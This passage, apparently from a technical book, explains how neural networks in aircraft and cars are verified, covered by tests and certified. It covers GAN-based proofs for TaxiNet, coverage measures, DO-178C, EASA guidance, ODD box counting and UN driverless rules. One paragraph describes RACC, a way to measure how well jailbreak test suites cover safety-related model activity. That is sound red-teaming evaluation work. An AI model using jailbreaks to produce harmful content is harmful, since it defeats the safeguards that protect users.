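Katz and colleagues replaced TaxiNet's camera with a network that produces images. They recorded 10,000 simulated images at positions up to 11 metres from the centreline and headings up to 30 degrees off, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway. They used these to train a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from recorded ones. The generator's inputs are the position, the heading error and two "latent" numbers, which have no fixed meaning but account for differences between images taken at the same position and heading, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. Most verifiers could not handle the generator's architecture, so the researchers trained a simpler network to copy its images.

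Joining this simplified generator to TaxiNet gives a single network that takes four numbers. The claimed set becomes every image that the generator can draw from permitted values of those numbers. The proof then resembles the one for collision avoidance:

1. Divide the positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, compute the smallest and largest steering angle that any state in the cell can produce with any latent values.
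3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could occupy one step later.
4. Mark the cells beyond the runway's edges, which are ten metres from the centreline, as failures. Working backward, mark every cell from which the aircraft might reach a marked one. From an unmarked cell, it cannot leave the runway.

The researchers proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. The marked cells on the runway are near the edges, with the aircraft pointing outward. The result is inconclusive for those cells because step 3 overestimates where the aircraft can go, although an aircraft in that position probably has no time to turn.

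They also proved that the aircraft is near the centre after 16 seconds, and remains there, if it starts anywhere on the runway with a heading within 10 degrees of the runway's direction. These starting states include an aircraft at the very edge pointing 10 degrees outward. At the taxiing speed of 5 metres per second, it drifts outward at almost 0.9 metres per second and crosses the edge before it can turn. The second result therefore does not imply that the aircraft stays on the runway on its way to the centre. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), which also studies TaxiNet, uses a different boundary and counts any position more than 8 metres from the centreline, or any heading more than 35 degrees off, as an error.

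Both proofs assume that the generator can draw every image the camera would record. To check this, Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the closest image the generator could draw to each recorded image. In the worst match for the generator they used, an edge line was at a slightly wrong angle. Another simplified generator, trained differently, drew only views between the dashes of the centreline, and its larger distances from the recorded images showed that it was missing other views. Using it would probably have made the proof easier, because the verifier would have had fewer images to check.

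The check used the same images on which the researchers had trained the generator, so it provides no evidence about other weather or times of day, which they leave to future work. A small distance between two images also does not guarantee similar steering commands. Earlier work they mention found sequences of pixel noise that could make a network steer the aircraft off the runway, and their own proof does not include noise.

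They also changed the claimed set after seeing their first verification results. The generator often drew flawed images when a latent number was near an end of its range, so they cut both ranges from ±1 to ±0.8, which removes 36% of the latent combinations. The reason is sound, because a camera would not record those flaws, and they report that the cut did not significantly worsen the distances. Comparing the regions proved safe before and after the cut would show how much the result depends on it.

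Because the latent numbers have no fixed meaning, nobody can say which conditions the range from −0.8 to 0.8 covers. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, therefore trained a model whose latent numbers are physical quantities, such as lighting, so that a range of these numbers specifies a range of conditions. On taxiing images not used in training, a version with 50,000 parameters had a typical pixel error of 0.037, compared with 0.041 for the simplified generator of 2021, which had 232,000 parameters.

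They ran their proofs on a different task, in which a car must brake for a stationary obstacle. They divided the starting states, with distances of up to 60 metres from the obstacle and speeds of up to 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells. Using a GAN from earlier work in place of the camera, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464. The previous best verifier had left 38% of the cells unresolved.

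Most of these failures have little to do with the camera. By the benchmark's figures, the car can slow by at most 7.9 metres per second squared, so in about 32% of the starting region it cannot stop in time even if it brakes fully from the first instant. The share of safe cells therefore depends heavily on how many such starts the region includes. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold for a system with a simulated camera, and that no formal guarantee connects their image model to the camera it replaces.

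### A set defined by the scene and the camera

Yang and Rinard build the set from a written description instead of examples. The description consists of a state space S, which contains every situation in which the network should work, and an observation process g, which gives the images g(s) that the camera could record in situation s. The claimed set is then

{x : x ∈ g(s) for some s in S}.

The situation that produces an image also determines the correct answer for it, so a proof can show that the network is accurate as well as stable.

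Their example is an idealised road. The camera can be up to 40 units (about two metres) to either side of the centreline and can turn up to 60 degrees either way. Geometry determines the brightness of each of the 32 by 32 pixels. Their algorithm, Tiler, divides the situations into 960,000 tiles, each covering 0.1 units and 0.1 degrees. For each tile it computes the range of brightness that each pixel can take, and a verifier bounds the network's output over all images within those ranges. If the true position in a tile lies between l and u, and the network's estimate lies between l′ and u′, the error is at most

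max(u′ − l, u − l′).

For a tile from 10.0 to 10.1 with estimates between 9.6 and 10.3, for example, the error is at most 0.5.

Over the whole claimed set, the position error is at most 12.66 units (about 63 centimetres) and the angle error is at most 7.13 degrees. Sampling found position errors of up to 9.12 units, so the position bound is not very loose. The position error is below 2.65 units (about 13 centimetres) for 99% of the possible positions and angles, though not necessarily for 99% of driving time.

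The proof assumes that the real road and camera behave as g describes, but the road in g has no shadows, worn paint or other cars. Katz and colleagues object that complicated real scenes often have no exact geometric mapping from state to image, which is why they trained a generator.

The system can also use the pixel ranges to detect some inputs outside the set. Every image in the claimed set fits the ranges of at least one tile, so the system can flag an image that fits none as outside. An image that fits a tile may still be outside the set, and Yang and Rinard know of no practical way to decide this exactly, even for their simple road. However, the network's output for any image that fits a tile stays within the bounds computed for that tile.

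The sky in this scene is perfectly black, so the range for each pixel in the top half of the image allows only one value. One speck of sensor noise there would put a photograph outside every tile. In a later version of the paper, Yang and Rinard describe flagging inputs that are neither in the set nor close to it. Running the strict test on photographs from real use would give a lower limit on the probability that a deployment input is outside the claimed set.

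### Bounds learned from activations

Cheng and colleagues examined a network developed by Audi that takes a camera image and computes the next point a car should drive to and its orientation there. They wanted to prove statements such as "if the road bends to the right, the network never suggests steering far to the left". Nobody can express "the road bends to the right" as limits on pixels, and networks of this kind are too large for verifiers to analyse whole. The team therefore defined the claimed set inside the network, using the activations (output values) of the neurons in a layer close to the end:

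1. Run the training images through the network and record the lowest and highest activation of each neuron in that layer. Where these ranges are too loose, also record the range of differences between neighbouring neurons.
2. Train a small classifier that uses the same activations to recognise whether the road bends to the right.
3. Try to prove that no combination of activations within the recorded limits makes the classifier report a right-hand bend while the rest of the network suggests steering far to the left.
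4. In operation, raise a warning whenever an activation leaves the recorded limits.

The method assumes that images in use produce activations within the recorded limits, and step 4 checks this continuously. The recorded data came from one segment of the German A9 motorway, so a car on other roads might trigger many warnings. If a strange image triggers no warning, the proof still applies to it, because the proof covers every combination of activations within the limits.

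The method also assumes that the classifier is right about every possible image, which the monitor does not check. If the classifier misses a right-hand bend, the proof does not apply to that image. Cheng and colleagues call the probability of such a miss γ and say that the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ. Labelled images kept out of training could be used to estimate γ. But γ is a share of all images, so it can be much smaller than the share of bends the classifier misses. If 10% of images show a right-hand bend and the classifier misses 2% of those, γ is 0.2% and the stated probability is 99.8%.

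Under these assumptions, the team proved that the network never outputs a path that steers far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never outputs a straight path on such bends, and they suspect that this is mainly because of the network itself. For some other conditions, such as traffic in adjacent lanes, the classifier did little better than chance. A network that outputs only a path tends to discard such information before its last layers, so this method cannot express every condition an engineer might care about.

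### Counting the combinations of features in a test suite

A tester without a proof may still want to know which kinds of image a test suite lacks. In *Input Distribution Coverage*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) proposed a measure based on a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few latent numbers and reconstructs it from them. For a collection of simple shapes, the network reduced images of 4,096 pixels to six latent numbers. Five appeared to correspond to horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape, and the sixth to nothing. The method filters out test images too unlike the training data, then splits the range of each latent number into intervals and counts how many combinations of intervals the remaining images reach. With five features and four intervals for each, there are 160 possible pairs of intervals from different features, and one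 image reaches ten of them.

Earlier coverage measures, which counted the activity of a network's internal neurons, could increase a test suite's score for including unrealistic images. Dola and colleagues found that test suites with higher coverage on their measure tended to contain more tests that revealed faults. Their measure was also more sensitive than the neuron measures to differences between tests.

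The latent numbers are not reliably labelled, so a tester who learns that a combination is missing may not know what to photograph. Latent numbers that represent physical quantities, like those of Akinwande and colleagues, could help. A more serious weakness is that the training data determine both the filter and the features. If the training images contain no snow, the filter may discard snowy test images as unrealistic, and a test suite could reach full coverage without including any snowy images.

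## How aviation regulators ask for coverage of the operating domain

Researchers themselves chose most of the claimed sets described so far. A company that wants to put software into an airliner also has to convince a certification authority that its tests were thorough enough. For conventional software, companies usually do this by following DO-178C, a standard that the US body RTCA published in 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes the same standard as ED-12C.

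Under DO-178C, engineers write requirements for the software, break them into more detailed ones, and trace the code back to them. They also write tests from the requirements and measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests ran. If part of the code never ran, the tests may not cover a case, a requirement may be missing, or the code may serve no purpose. Structural coverage can reveal these problems, but it does not show that the code is correct.

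The standard requires stricter test coverage where a failure would do more harm. At the level for major failures, the tests must run every statement. At the next level, every decision in the code must also come out both true and false. For software whose failure could be catastrophic, the tests must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own, which is called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

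As an invented example, suppose the software should extend the spoilers on the wings only if the pilot has armed them and either the wheels are spinning or there is weight on the landing gear. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Armed | Wheels spinning | Weight on gear | Spoilers extend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
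| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the pilot armed the spoilers, tests 1 and 3 only in whether the wheels are spinning, and tests 3 and 4 only in the weight on the gear. The outcome changes within each pair. Tests 1 and 2 alone would produce both outcomes, but if a programmer forgot the landing gear, they would miss the mistake and test 4 would catch it.

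Suppose the programmer misplaced a bracket, so that the spoilers extend if they are armed and the wheels are spinning, or if there is weight on the gear. All four tests still pass and still achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code. But the spoilers now extend whenever there is weight on the gear, even if the pilot never armed them. To find this mistake, a tester would have to think of trying unarmed spoilers with weight on the gear.

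### Why certification does not rest on a measured failure rate

Regulators expect a failure that could destroy a large airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody can show by testing that software meets such a target. By the rule of three, the test would require three billion hours of realistic operation without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A thousand computers running day and night would still need about 342 years. A change to the software during that time could invalidate the hours already collected.

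Butler and Finelli also considered some apparent shortcuts. One is to repair faults during testing and extrapolate from the falling failure rate, but the tests would still take far too long for such low failure rates. Another is to have several teams write the same program and run the versions side by side. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and do so independently, the chance that both fail in a given hour is 10⁻¹⁰. But if one failure in a thousand is common to both versions, that chance is at least 10⁻⁸, ten times the limit. Showing by experiment that shared failures are rare enough would take about as long as testing for the target directly.

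Certification therefore relies on indirect evidence, including a disciplined process, traceable requirements and structural coverage. The safety record of airliners gives some reason to trust this evidence, but that record comes from software whose logic people wrote and could review line by line.

### Why code coverage says little about a neural network

Structural coverage is informative when different behaviours take different paths through the code. A neural network runs the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a single test can execute nearly all of its code. In an ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network, the branches are in the 300 neurons, each of which outputs either a positive number (on) or zero (off). A few inputs might switch every neuron both on and off, which would satisfy MC/DC for those branches. But the network's advice depends on the combination of neurons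 that are on, and 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations.

Requirements are also hard to trace, because no engineer can say which requirement a particular weight in the network serves. In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) acknowledges that breaking requirements down step by step may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data.

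Researchers have tried to adapt code coverage to neural networks by counting neurons instead of lines of code. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. If the tests activate 270 of 300 neurons, coverage is 90%. The measure is easy to compute for a small network, but activating a neuron is not a distinct behaviour the way taking a branch in a program often is.

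The evidence that higher neuron coverage means better tests is weak. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues generated test suites designed to increase neuron coverage. The suites with higher coverage found fewer defects, their inputs were less natural, and they were more biased toward particular outputs. A team that aimed for high neuron coverage could therefore make its tests worse.

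For language models, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, propose measuring only the internal activity that relates to safety. They focus on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to produce harmful content despite its training. They start with a small calibration set of harmful prompts, record the model's internal activations at one layer, and use a standard statistical method to find the directions in which these activations vary most. For a test prompt x, the score on direction j is

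fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ₀)

where h(x) is the model's activation, μ₀ is the average over the calibration set, and vⱼ is the direction. Six coverage measures then summarise how well a test suite reaches these directions, separately and in combination.

Wei and colleagues say a good measure should respond to effective jailbreaks and ignore both harmless prompts and rewordings of prompts already in the suite. They found that their measures did this on several models, while neuron-based measures could not distinguish useful additions from useless ones. Their measures also responded to the variety of risks in a suite. This is evidence that the measures track the quality of a jailbreak test suite, although by the researchers' own criteria. The calibration prompts determine what there is to cover, so if none of them concerns a certain kind of harm, a suite may score well without testing for it. And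 because harmless prompts are meant to add nothing, a high score does not indicate how much of ordinary use the tests have reached.

### From coverage of code to coverage of data

Issue 2 of EASA's Concept Paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, keeps conventional methods for the system as a whole but adds "learning assurance" for the part that learns. Learning assurance requires evidence about the data as well as the model. The paper covers systems that assist people or act under their full oversight. It is guidance for companies preparing an application, not a regulation, though EASA may refer to it in individual projects.

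The paper distinguishes two descriptions of where a system should work. The operational domain (OD) lists the conditions for the whole system, such as altitude, weather and type of airport. The operational design domain (ODD), as EASA uses the term, is a more detailed list for the learned component alone. For a camera system, it might add image brightness, contrast and the blur caused by vibration. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) traces the ODD concept to the car industry. The permitted range of one parameter can depend on the value of another. Experts on both the aircraft system and the learned component should review the parameters, their ranges and how they depend on each other.

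The ODD can be narrower than the OD. EASA's example is stricter weather limits that confine a model to conditions in which it performs as required. EASA also suggests that developers might stop refining the ODD once the model meets certain performance requirements. A developer could therefore improve a reported result by leaving out conditions in which the model performs badly. This is legitimate if the rest of the system detects those conditions and handles them another way. Otherwise aircraft will still meet them, and the probability that a deployment input lies outside the claimed set rises by the share of deployment inputs left out.

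Applicants must also show that their data are complete and representative. Data are complete if they cover every part of the ODD. One way to check this is to divide the range of every parameter into intervals, which splits the ODD into boxes ("hypercubes"), and count the examples in each box. Data are representative if they follow the right distribution. A statistical test can check this for simple parameters such as altitude or time of day. Checking is harder for images because, according to the paper, nobody can list every possible background.

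Completeness and representativeness can conflict. Suppose one landing in 200 takes place in snow. A representative test set of 2,000 landings would then include about ten in snow. If the system fails in a tenth of snowy landings, there is a 35% chance that all ten succeed and testers miss the problem. With 200 snowy landings they would almost certainly see it, but they would have to re-weight the results, as described earlier, to estimate the failure rate in use. EASA asks for both properties in the training, validation and test data.

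Two of the paper's objectives require applicants to check their earlier work. DM-08 requires them to reassess whether the ODD was right and to confirm that the test data cover all of it. LM-16 requires them to confirm that they have finished verifying the trained model. That verification includes evaluating the model's performance with "a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters" and checking that the model remains stable under small disturbances across the whole ODD.

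Covering pairs takes far fewer tests than covering every combination. Ten parameters with five intervals each give 5¹⁰ boxes, or about 9.8 million. The 45 pairs of parameters have 25 combinations of intervals each, or 1,125 in total. One test covers 45 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen tests could cover them all. Those tests would leave nearly every box empty and could miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as low sun, a wet runway and faded paint. Coverage also depends on how finely the applicant divides each range, which the paper leaves to be decided case by case.

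None of this is binding yet. In November 2025 EASA published a first proposal for rules, with general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not published its responses (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal, adapting the framework to particular areas of aviation, would follow in 2026. EASA (2026) also put out a draft of Issue 3 of the Concept Paper, open for comment until August, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with no human present.

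The industry standard meant to set out the detailed process is also late. EUROCAE and the US-based SAE International are writing it together as ED-324 and ARP6983. Their August 2025 presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The page of the responsible working group, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

### What the MLEAP project could measure

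EASA specifies what applicants should show but not which tools to use, as *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out. To find suitable tools, the European Union funded Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), a two-year project by Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis. They tried methods on small practice data sets, then on larger ones, and then on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and reproducing the ACAS Xu tables.

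*MLEAP*, the final report by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, identifies more than fifteen factors that affect whether data are complete and representative. Ideally a method would measure each factor separately, but none of the methods tested could isolate even a few, mainly because most were designed for other purposes. All gave imprecise information that experts had to interpret, and the experiments on speech data produced nothing useful. The team still considers the methods helpful in combination and calls the overall results encouraging.

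One of the methods compresses the data to two or three dimensions and plots them so that an engineer can look for gaps and clusters. The engineer has to interpret each gap, because it may represent a condition that nobody recorded or one that cannot occur. The data also determine the plot's dimensions, as they determined the features in Dola and colleagues' measure, so a collection with no photographs of icy wings may show no gap.

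The team recommends using the ODD to plan data collection, then using the trained model's errors to find what the data set still lacks. This should improve the data set, but errors can only reveal a neglected condition if the test data include some examples of it.

The project also examined generalisation bounds, which are mathematical limits on how much worse a model will perform in use than in development. EASA gives a standard example. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference between the two error rates is less than

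√[(d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

where n is the number of training examples and d measures how complex the patterns are that this type of model can fit. With d = 100,000, a million examples and δ = 5%, the bound is 0.55. An error rate of 1% in development would then be compatible with one of more than 50% in flight. Bringing the bound down to 0.01 would take about 12 billion examples. Galibert and colleagues obtained precise bounds for moderately sized networks, but their results for deep networks were inconclusive. Like the rule of three, even a tight bound holds only if the data come from the distribution met in use.

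### Counting the boxes

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, turn the idea of dividing the ODD into boxes into a full procedure. They work at the German Aerospace Center, DLR. Their steps are:

1. Merge parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and the intensity of precipitation.
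2. Work out how the remaining parameters depend on each other, from physics where possible and otherwise from data.
3. Use these dependencies to remove combinations that cannot occur or do not matter for safety.
4. Divide each range into intervals, with finer ones where the parameter is more critical.
5. Count the boxes that contain at least one tested scenario. If any box is empty, create a scenario for it, run it and count again.

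Coverage is the number of boxes reached divided by the number that remain after step 3, and the procedure ends when it equals one.

They tried this on VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that advises pilots to climb or descend. The system was too small to need step 1. They assumed that every part of a parameter's range was equally critical, so they divided each range into intervals of equal width.

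| Parameter | Range | Intervals at first | Intervals used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | nine values | 9 | 1 |

The original division has 55,296,000 boxes. Holding the intruder in level flight and ignoring the previous advisory leaves 192,000. The researchers then removed encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart vertically to collide in the time left. With t seconds to go, a near collision is possible only if the difference in altitude is at most

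100 + 53.3t feet

because the ownship can climb or descend at up to 53.3 feet per second and a near collision means coming within 100 feet. At ten seconds the limit is 633 feet, and beyond about 26 seconds the whole altitude range stays in. They also removed encounters in which the vertical gap is growing. This left 76,416 boxes, about 60% fewer than 192,000.

Stefani and colleagues counted coverage using 1.97 million data points from their earlier simulations. These reached 6,455 of the 192,000 boxes (3.4%), and 2,001 of the 76,416 that remained after the irrelevant ones were removed (2.6%). More than two-thirds of the boxes reached were therefore irrelevant. Stefani and colleagues expected low coverage because the earlier simulations had not aimed for it. The count still shows that nearly two million data points can leave most boxes empty, and testers can use the list of empty boxes to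 choose what to test next.

The researchers say that the 60% reduction keeps every combination that matters for safety. The altitude limit supports this well because it follows from how fast the aircraft can move. Removing encounters with a growing gap is harder to justify. The gap stops growing if the ownship reverses its vertical motion, which the system under test can advise the pilot to do. In the ACAS Xu study by Bak and Tran, one collision happened because the system turned an aircraft back into the path of an intruder it was already moving away from. A coverage count that leaves out separating aircraft would not prompt anyone to test for the vertical equivalent.

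The larger cut, from 55 million boxes to 192,000, came from dropping two parameters: the intruder's vertical motion and the previous advisory. One scenario in each of the 192,000 boxes would give 100% coverage, but would reach only 0.35% of the original boxes. Intruders do climb and descend, and ACAS Xu has separate networks for each previous advisory. A count that ignored the previous advisory could therefore reach 100% when only one-fifth of the networks had been run.

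Both parameters were at least on the list before the researchers dropped them. A parameter that nobody listed, such as a delay in the position data or a slow response by the pilot, does not affect the count. Suppose a test suite fills every box, but all of its scenarios have the same short delay. If an engineer adds delay as a parameter with five intervals, coverage drops from 100% to 20%, although neither the system nor the tests have changed. No coverage figure can show that the list is long enough. Finding missing parameters depends on the experts who review the ODD and on what turns up in operation.

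A box counts as covered after a single scenario, whether or not the system behaved correctly in it. Each box spans 30 feet of altitude, 200 feet per minute of vertical speed and one second, and the system's advice might change within it. Stefani and colleagues describe coverage as necessary but not sufficient for safety, and present their study as a proof of concept. They also acknowledge that giving all boxes equal weight can direct effort to situations that hardly ever occur. Leaving out the improbable boxes would save work, but they say the certification authority would have to agree.

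### Monitoring the domain during flight

If engineers cannot widen the domain in which a network is reliable, they can try to stop the system from relying on it outside that domain. A runtime monitor compares current conditions with the operational design domain (ODD) and, when they fall outside it, warns the crew or switches to a simpler system. EASA expects applicants to include requirements for monitoring the ODD and for detecting inputs unlike the development data. The monitor helps only if it detects these inputs and the fallback is safe.

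A monitor can check altitude or speed simply by comparing a reading with a limit. Camera images need an indirect check, such as the limits on neuron activations that Cheng and colleagues recorded, and such checks make mistakes. Suppose one image in a thousand is outside the domain, and a monitor detects 95% of these but also raises a false alarm on 1% of normal images. In a million images, it catches 950 of the 1,000 outside the domain and misses 50. It also raises 9,990 false alarms, so more than nine in ten alarms are false. A crew may learn to ignore such a monitor. A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more of the images outside the domain.

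A monitor built from the ODD has the same gaps as the ODD. If the ODD does not list delay in the position data as a parameter, the monitor will not check for it. Checking each parameter separately can also let through a forbidden combination, as with the irregular sets that Song and colleagues found. If the monitor and the network share a faulty sensor, the monitor may not detect that the network is receiving a false reading.

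Another danger is a change in how often conditions occur within the operational design domain (ODD). Suppose a landing system fails once in 10,000 landings in clear air and once in 100 in haze, and the ODD includes both. If the share of landings in haze rises from 1% to 20%, the overall failure rate increases about tenfold, from one in 5,000 to one in 480. Every landing is still within the ODD, so the monitor would not raise an alarm. Engineers could notice the change by comparing records from many flights with the frequencies they assumed, and EASA recommends methods for detecting such drift in recorded data.

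Even a correct alarm can come too late. On the invented cambered road, the controller cannot bring back a vehicle that is more than five metres from the centre, so an alarm at six metres is useless unless the fallback can steer harder. A warning can also come too late in an aircraft close to the ground, because the crew needs time to understand it and take over. The monitor's limits must therefore be set far enough inside the region where recovery is possible, which makes the usable domain smaller than the one in which the network performs well.

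## Which road scenarios a driverless-car maker must cover

Nobody has a complete list of the situations a car can meet in a city, such as a mattress in its lane or a police officer waving it through a red light. On 24 June 2026, WP.29, a United Nations forum on vehicle regulations, adopted rules for fully driverless systems. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first international rules for such systems. They leave much of the choice of scenarios to the manufacturer.

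WP.29 adopted two texts with a common technical core. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty. Once such a regulation is adopted, each member country should start turning all or part of it into national law, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road safety agency. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty, whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but Regulation 185 will take longer. Members have six months to object from 30 July, when the United Nations (2026) issued the treaty notice, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

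### What the manufacturer has to show

In March 2026 the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the rules rely less on strict tests with pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after release. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, reproduces the minutes. A safety case, as the law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. In outline, the manufacturer has to:

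1. Declare the operational design domain (ODD), for example motorways in dry weather.
2. Select scenarios from it and explain the selection.
3. Test the system in simulation, on a track and on public roads.
4. Argue in the safety case that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent human.
5. Monitor the vehicles after release and report on how they perform.

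One paragraph, as given in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, governs the selection of scenarios. The manufacturer must describe how it covers "the reasonably foreseeable situations and conditions that the ADS [automated driving system] will encounter". The guarantee is therefore claimed over every reasonably foreseeable situation within the declared operational design domain. The manufacturer sets the limits of that domain and is the first to judge which situations within it are foreseeable.

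Each kind of test makes up for a weakness in the others. A simulator can repeat a dangerous scenario thousands of times, but its pedestrians behave only as the programmers expected. A track test uses the real car, but with a staged hazard, such as a dummy on a rail. On public roads, other people behave naturally, but the testers can't choose which situations they meet.

The manufacturer also has some say over the standard its car is compared against. Draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the "competent and careful" human driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it, and the guidance doesn't presume that any one approach is better than the others. Two companies could therefore assess the same car against different hypothetical human drivers.

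### Who may add or vary a scenario

Both regulations provide for confirmatory tests, in which an assessor checks the manufacturer's claims. It is less settled how far the assessor may depart from the manufacturer's own scenarios. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed explanatory text on this, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Under the proposal, assessors would take into account the ODD, the system's description and the safety claims when choosing scenarios, and could test inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it.

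SAE International, which is also helping to write the aviation standard, proposed going further. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its text would let an assessor name scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence and ask for tests of them. The assessor could also vary the starting conditions and parameter ranges of scenarios the manufacturer had tested. Varying the ranges matters because a result can change just outside them. In Bak and Tran's study of collision avoidance, the system was proved safe under one set of speed limits, but a collision occurred when one limit was lowered by 50 feet per second.

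Neither proposal is law. Both concern a guidance document that WP.29 may adopt in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The document is meant to explain the rules without adding obligations, so a manufacturer that refused to cover an extra scenario might argue that the regulation itself did not require it.

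The assessment rules have other problems too. In September 2026 the UK pointed out, in a paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), that Regulation 185 has no specific provision for assessing some of its requirements, while some assessment provisions correspond to no requirement. The EU's experience suggests that settling such details takes years. The EU has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, and the European Commission (2025) was still adding guidance on the authority's tests and the ODD three years later.

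In some countries there may be no assessor before release. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, notes that countries can apply the global regulation through self-certification. In the US, which already regulates cars this way, manufacturers declare that their vehicles comply, and the government can investigate and order recalls afterwards. Under that system, an outsider might not examine the choice of scenarios until after a crash.

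### Known and unknown hazards

Much of the engineering method behind these rules comes from ISO 21448, a standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, such as a sensor that stops working. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, such as when a camera works but the network processing its images fails to recognise a person carrying a large sheet of plywood. It also covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee.

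SOTIF divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The work differs for each:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Retest when the software changes | Improve the system or restrict its use, then retest |
| **Unknown** | No action possible or needed | Search for them in simulation, road driving and incident reports |

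Suppose road testing shows that the car brakes too late for people carrying plywood. The scenario was already hazardous, but now the engineers know about it. If they retrain the network and the car passes new tests, it becomes a known scenario that is no longer hazardous. Engineers can instead exclude some conditions from the operational design domain (ODD), but excluding people carrying plywood isn't practical for a car that drives on city streets.

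Engineers can estimate how often a car will meet a type of situation missing from their records, even though they cannot count the unknown hazardous scenarios. The statistician I. J. Good published a rule for this in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. If n encounters drawn from real traffic include k types that appear exactly once, the probability that the next encounter is of a new type is about k/n. With 100,000 encounters and 40 types seen once, the probability is about one in 2,500. A fleet with a million encounters a day would then have about 400 a day of an unrecorded type.

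Most of those 400 would probably be harmless, since the rule estimates novelty, not danger. The estimate also depends on how finely engineers divide encounters into types. If they treat every person crossing the road as one type, the plywood will never count as new.

### One cut-in at three levels of detail

German researchers working on the test methods of the PEGASUS project introduced three levels for describing a scenario. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "on a motorway, a slower car moves into the lane just ahead". A logical scenario turns this into parameters with ranges, and a concrete scenario gives each parameter one value. For an invented version of this manoeuvre, known as a cut-in, they might be:

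| Parameter | Logical scenario | One concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated car | 20–35 metres per second | 30 |
| Speed at which the gap closes | 0–20 metres per second | 10 |
| Gap as the other car enters the lane | 5–60 metres | 15 |
| Sideways speed of the other car | 0.5–2 metres per second | 1 |

Ten values for each parameter give 10,000 concrete scenarios.

In some of these no car could avoid a crash. UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for automated lane keeping, therefore sets a limit for cut-ins. It assumes that the automated car starts braking after 0.35 seconds and slows by 6 metres per second squared. If the gap is closing at v metres per second, the car uses up 0.35v metres before it brakes and v²/12 metres while it brakes. It must therefore avoid a collision whenever

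gap > 0.35v + v²/12,

provided that the other car keeps its speed and has been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second the limit is 11.8 metres, so the car has to manage the concrete scenario in the table. At 15 metres per second the limit is 24 metres, and a crash from a gap of 15 metres would not break the rule.

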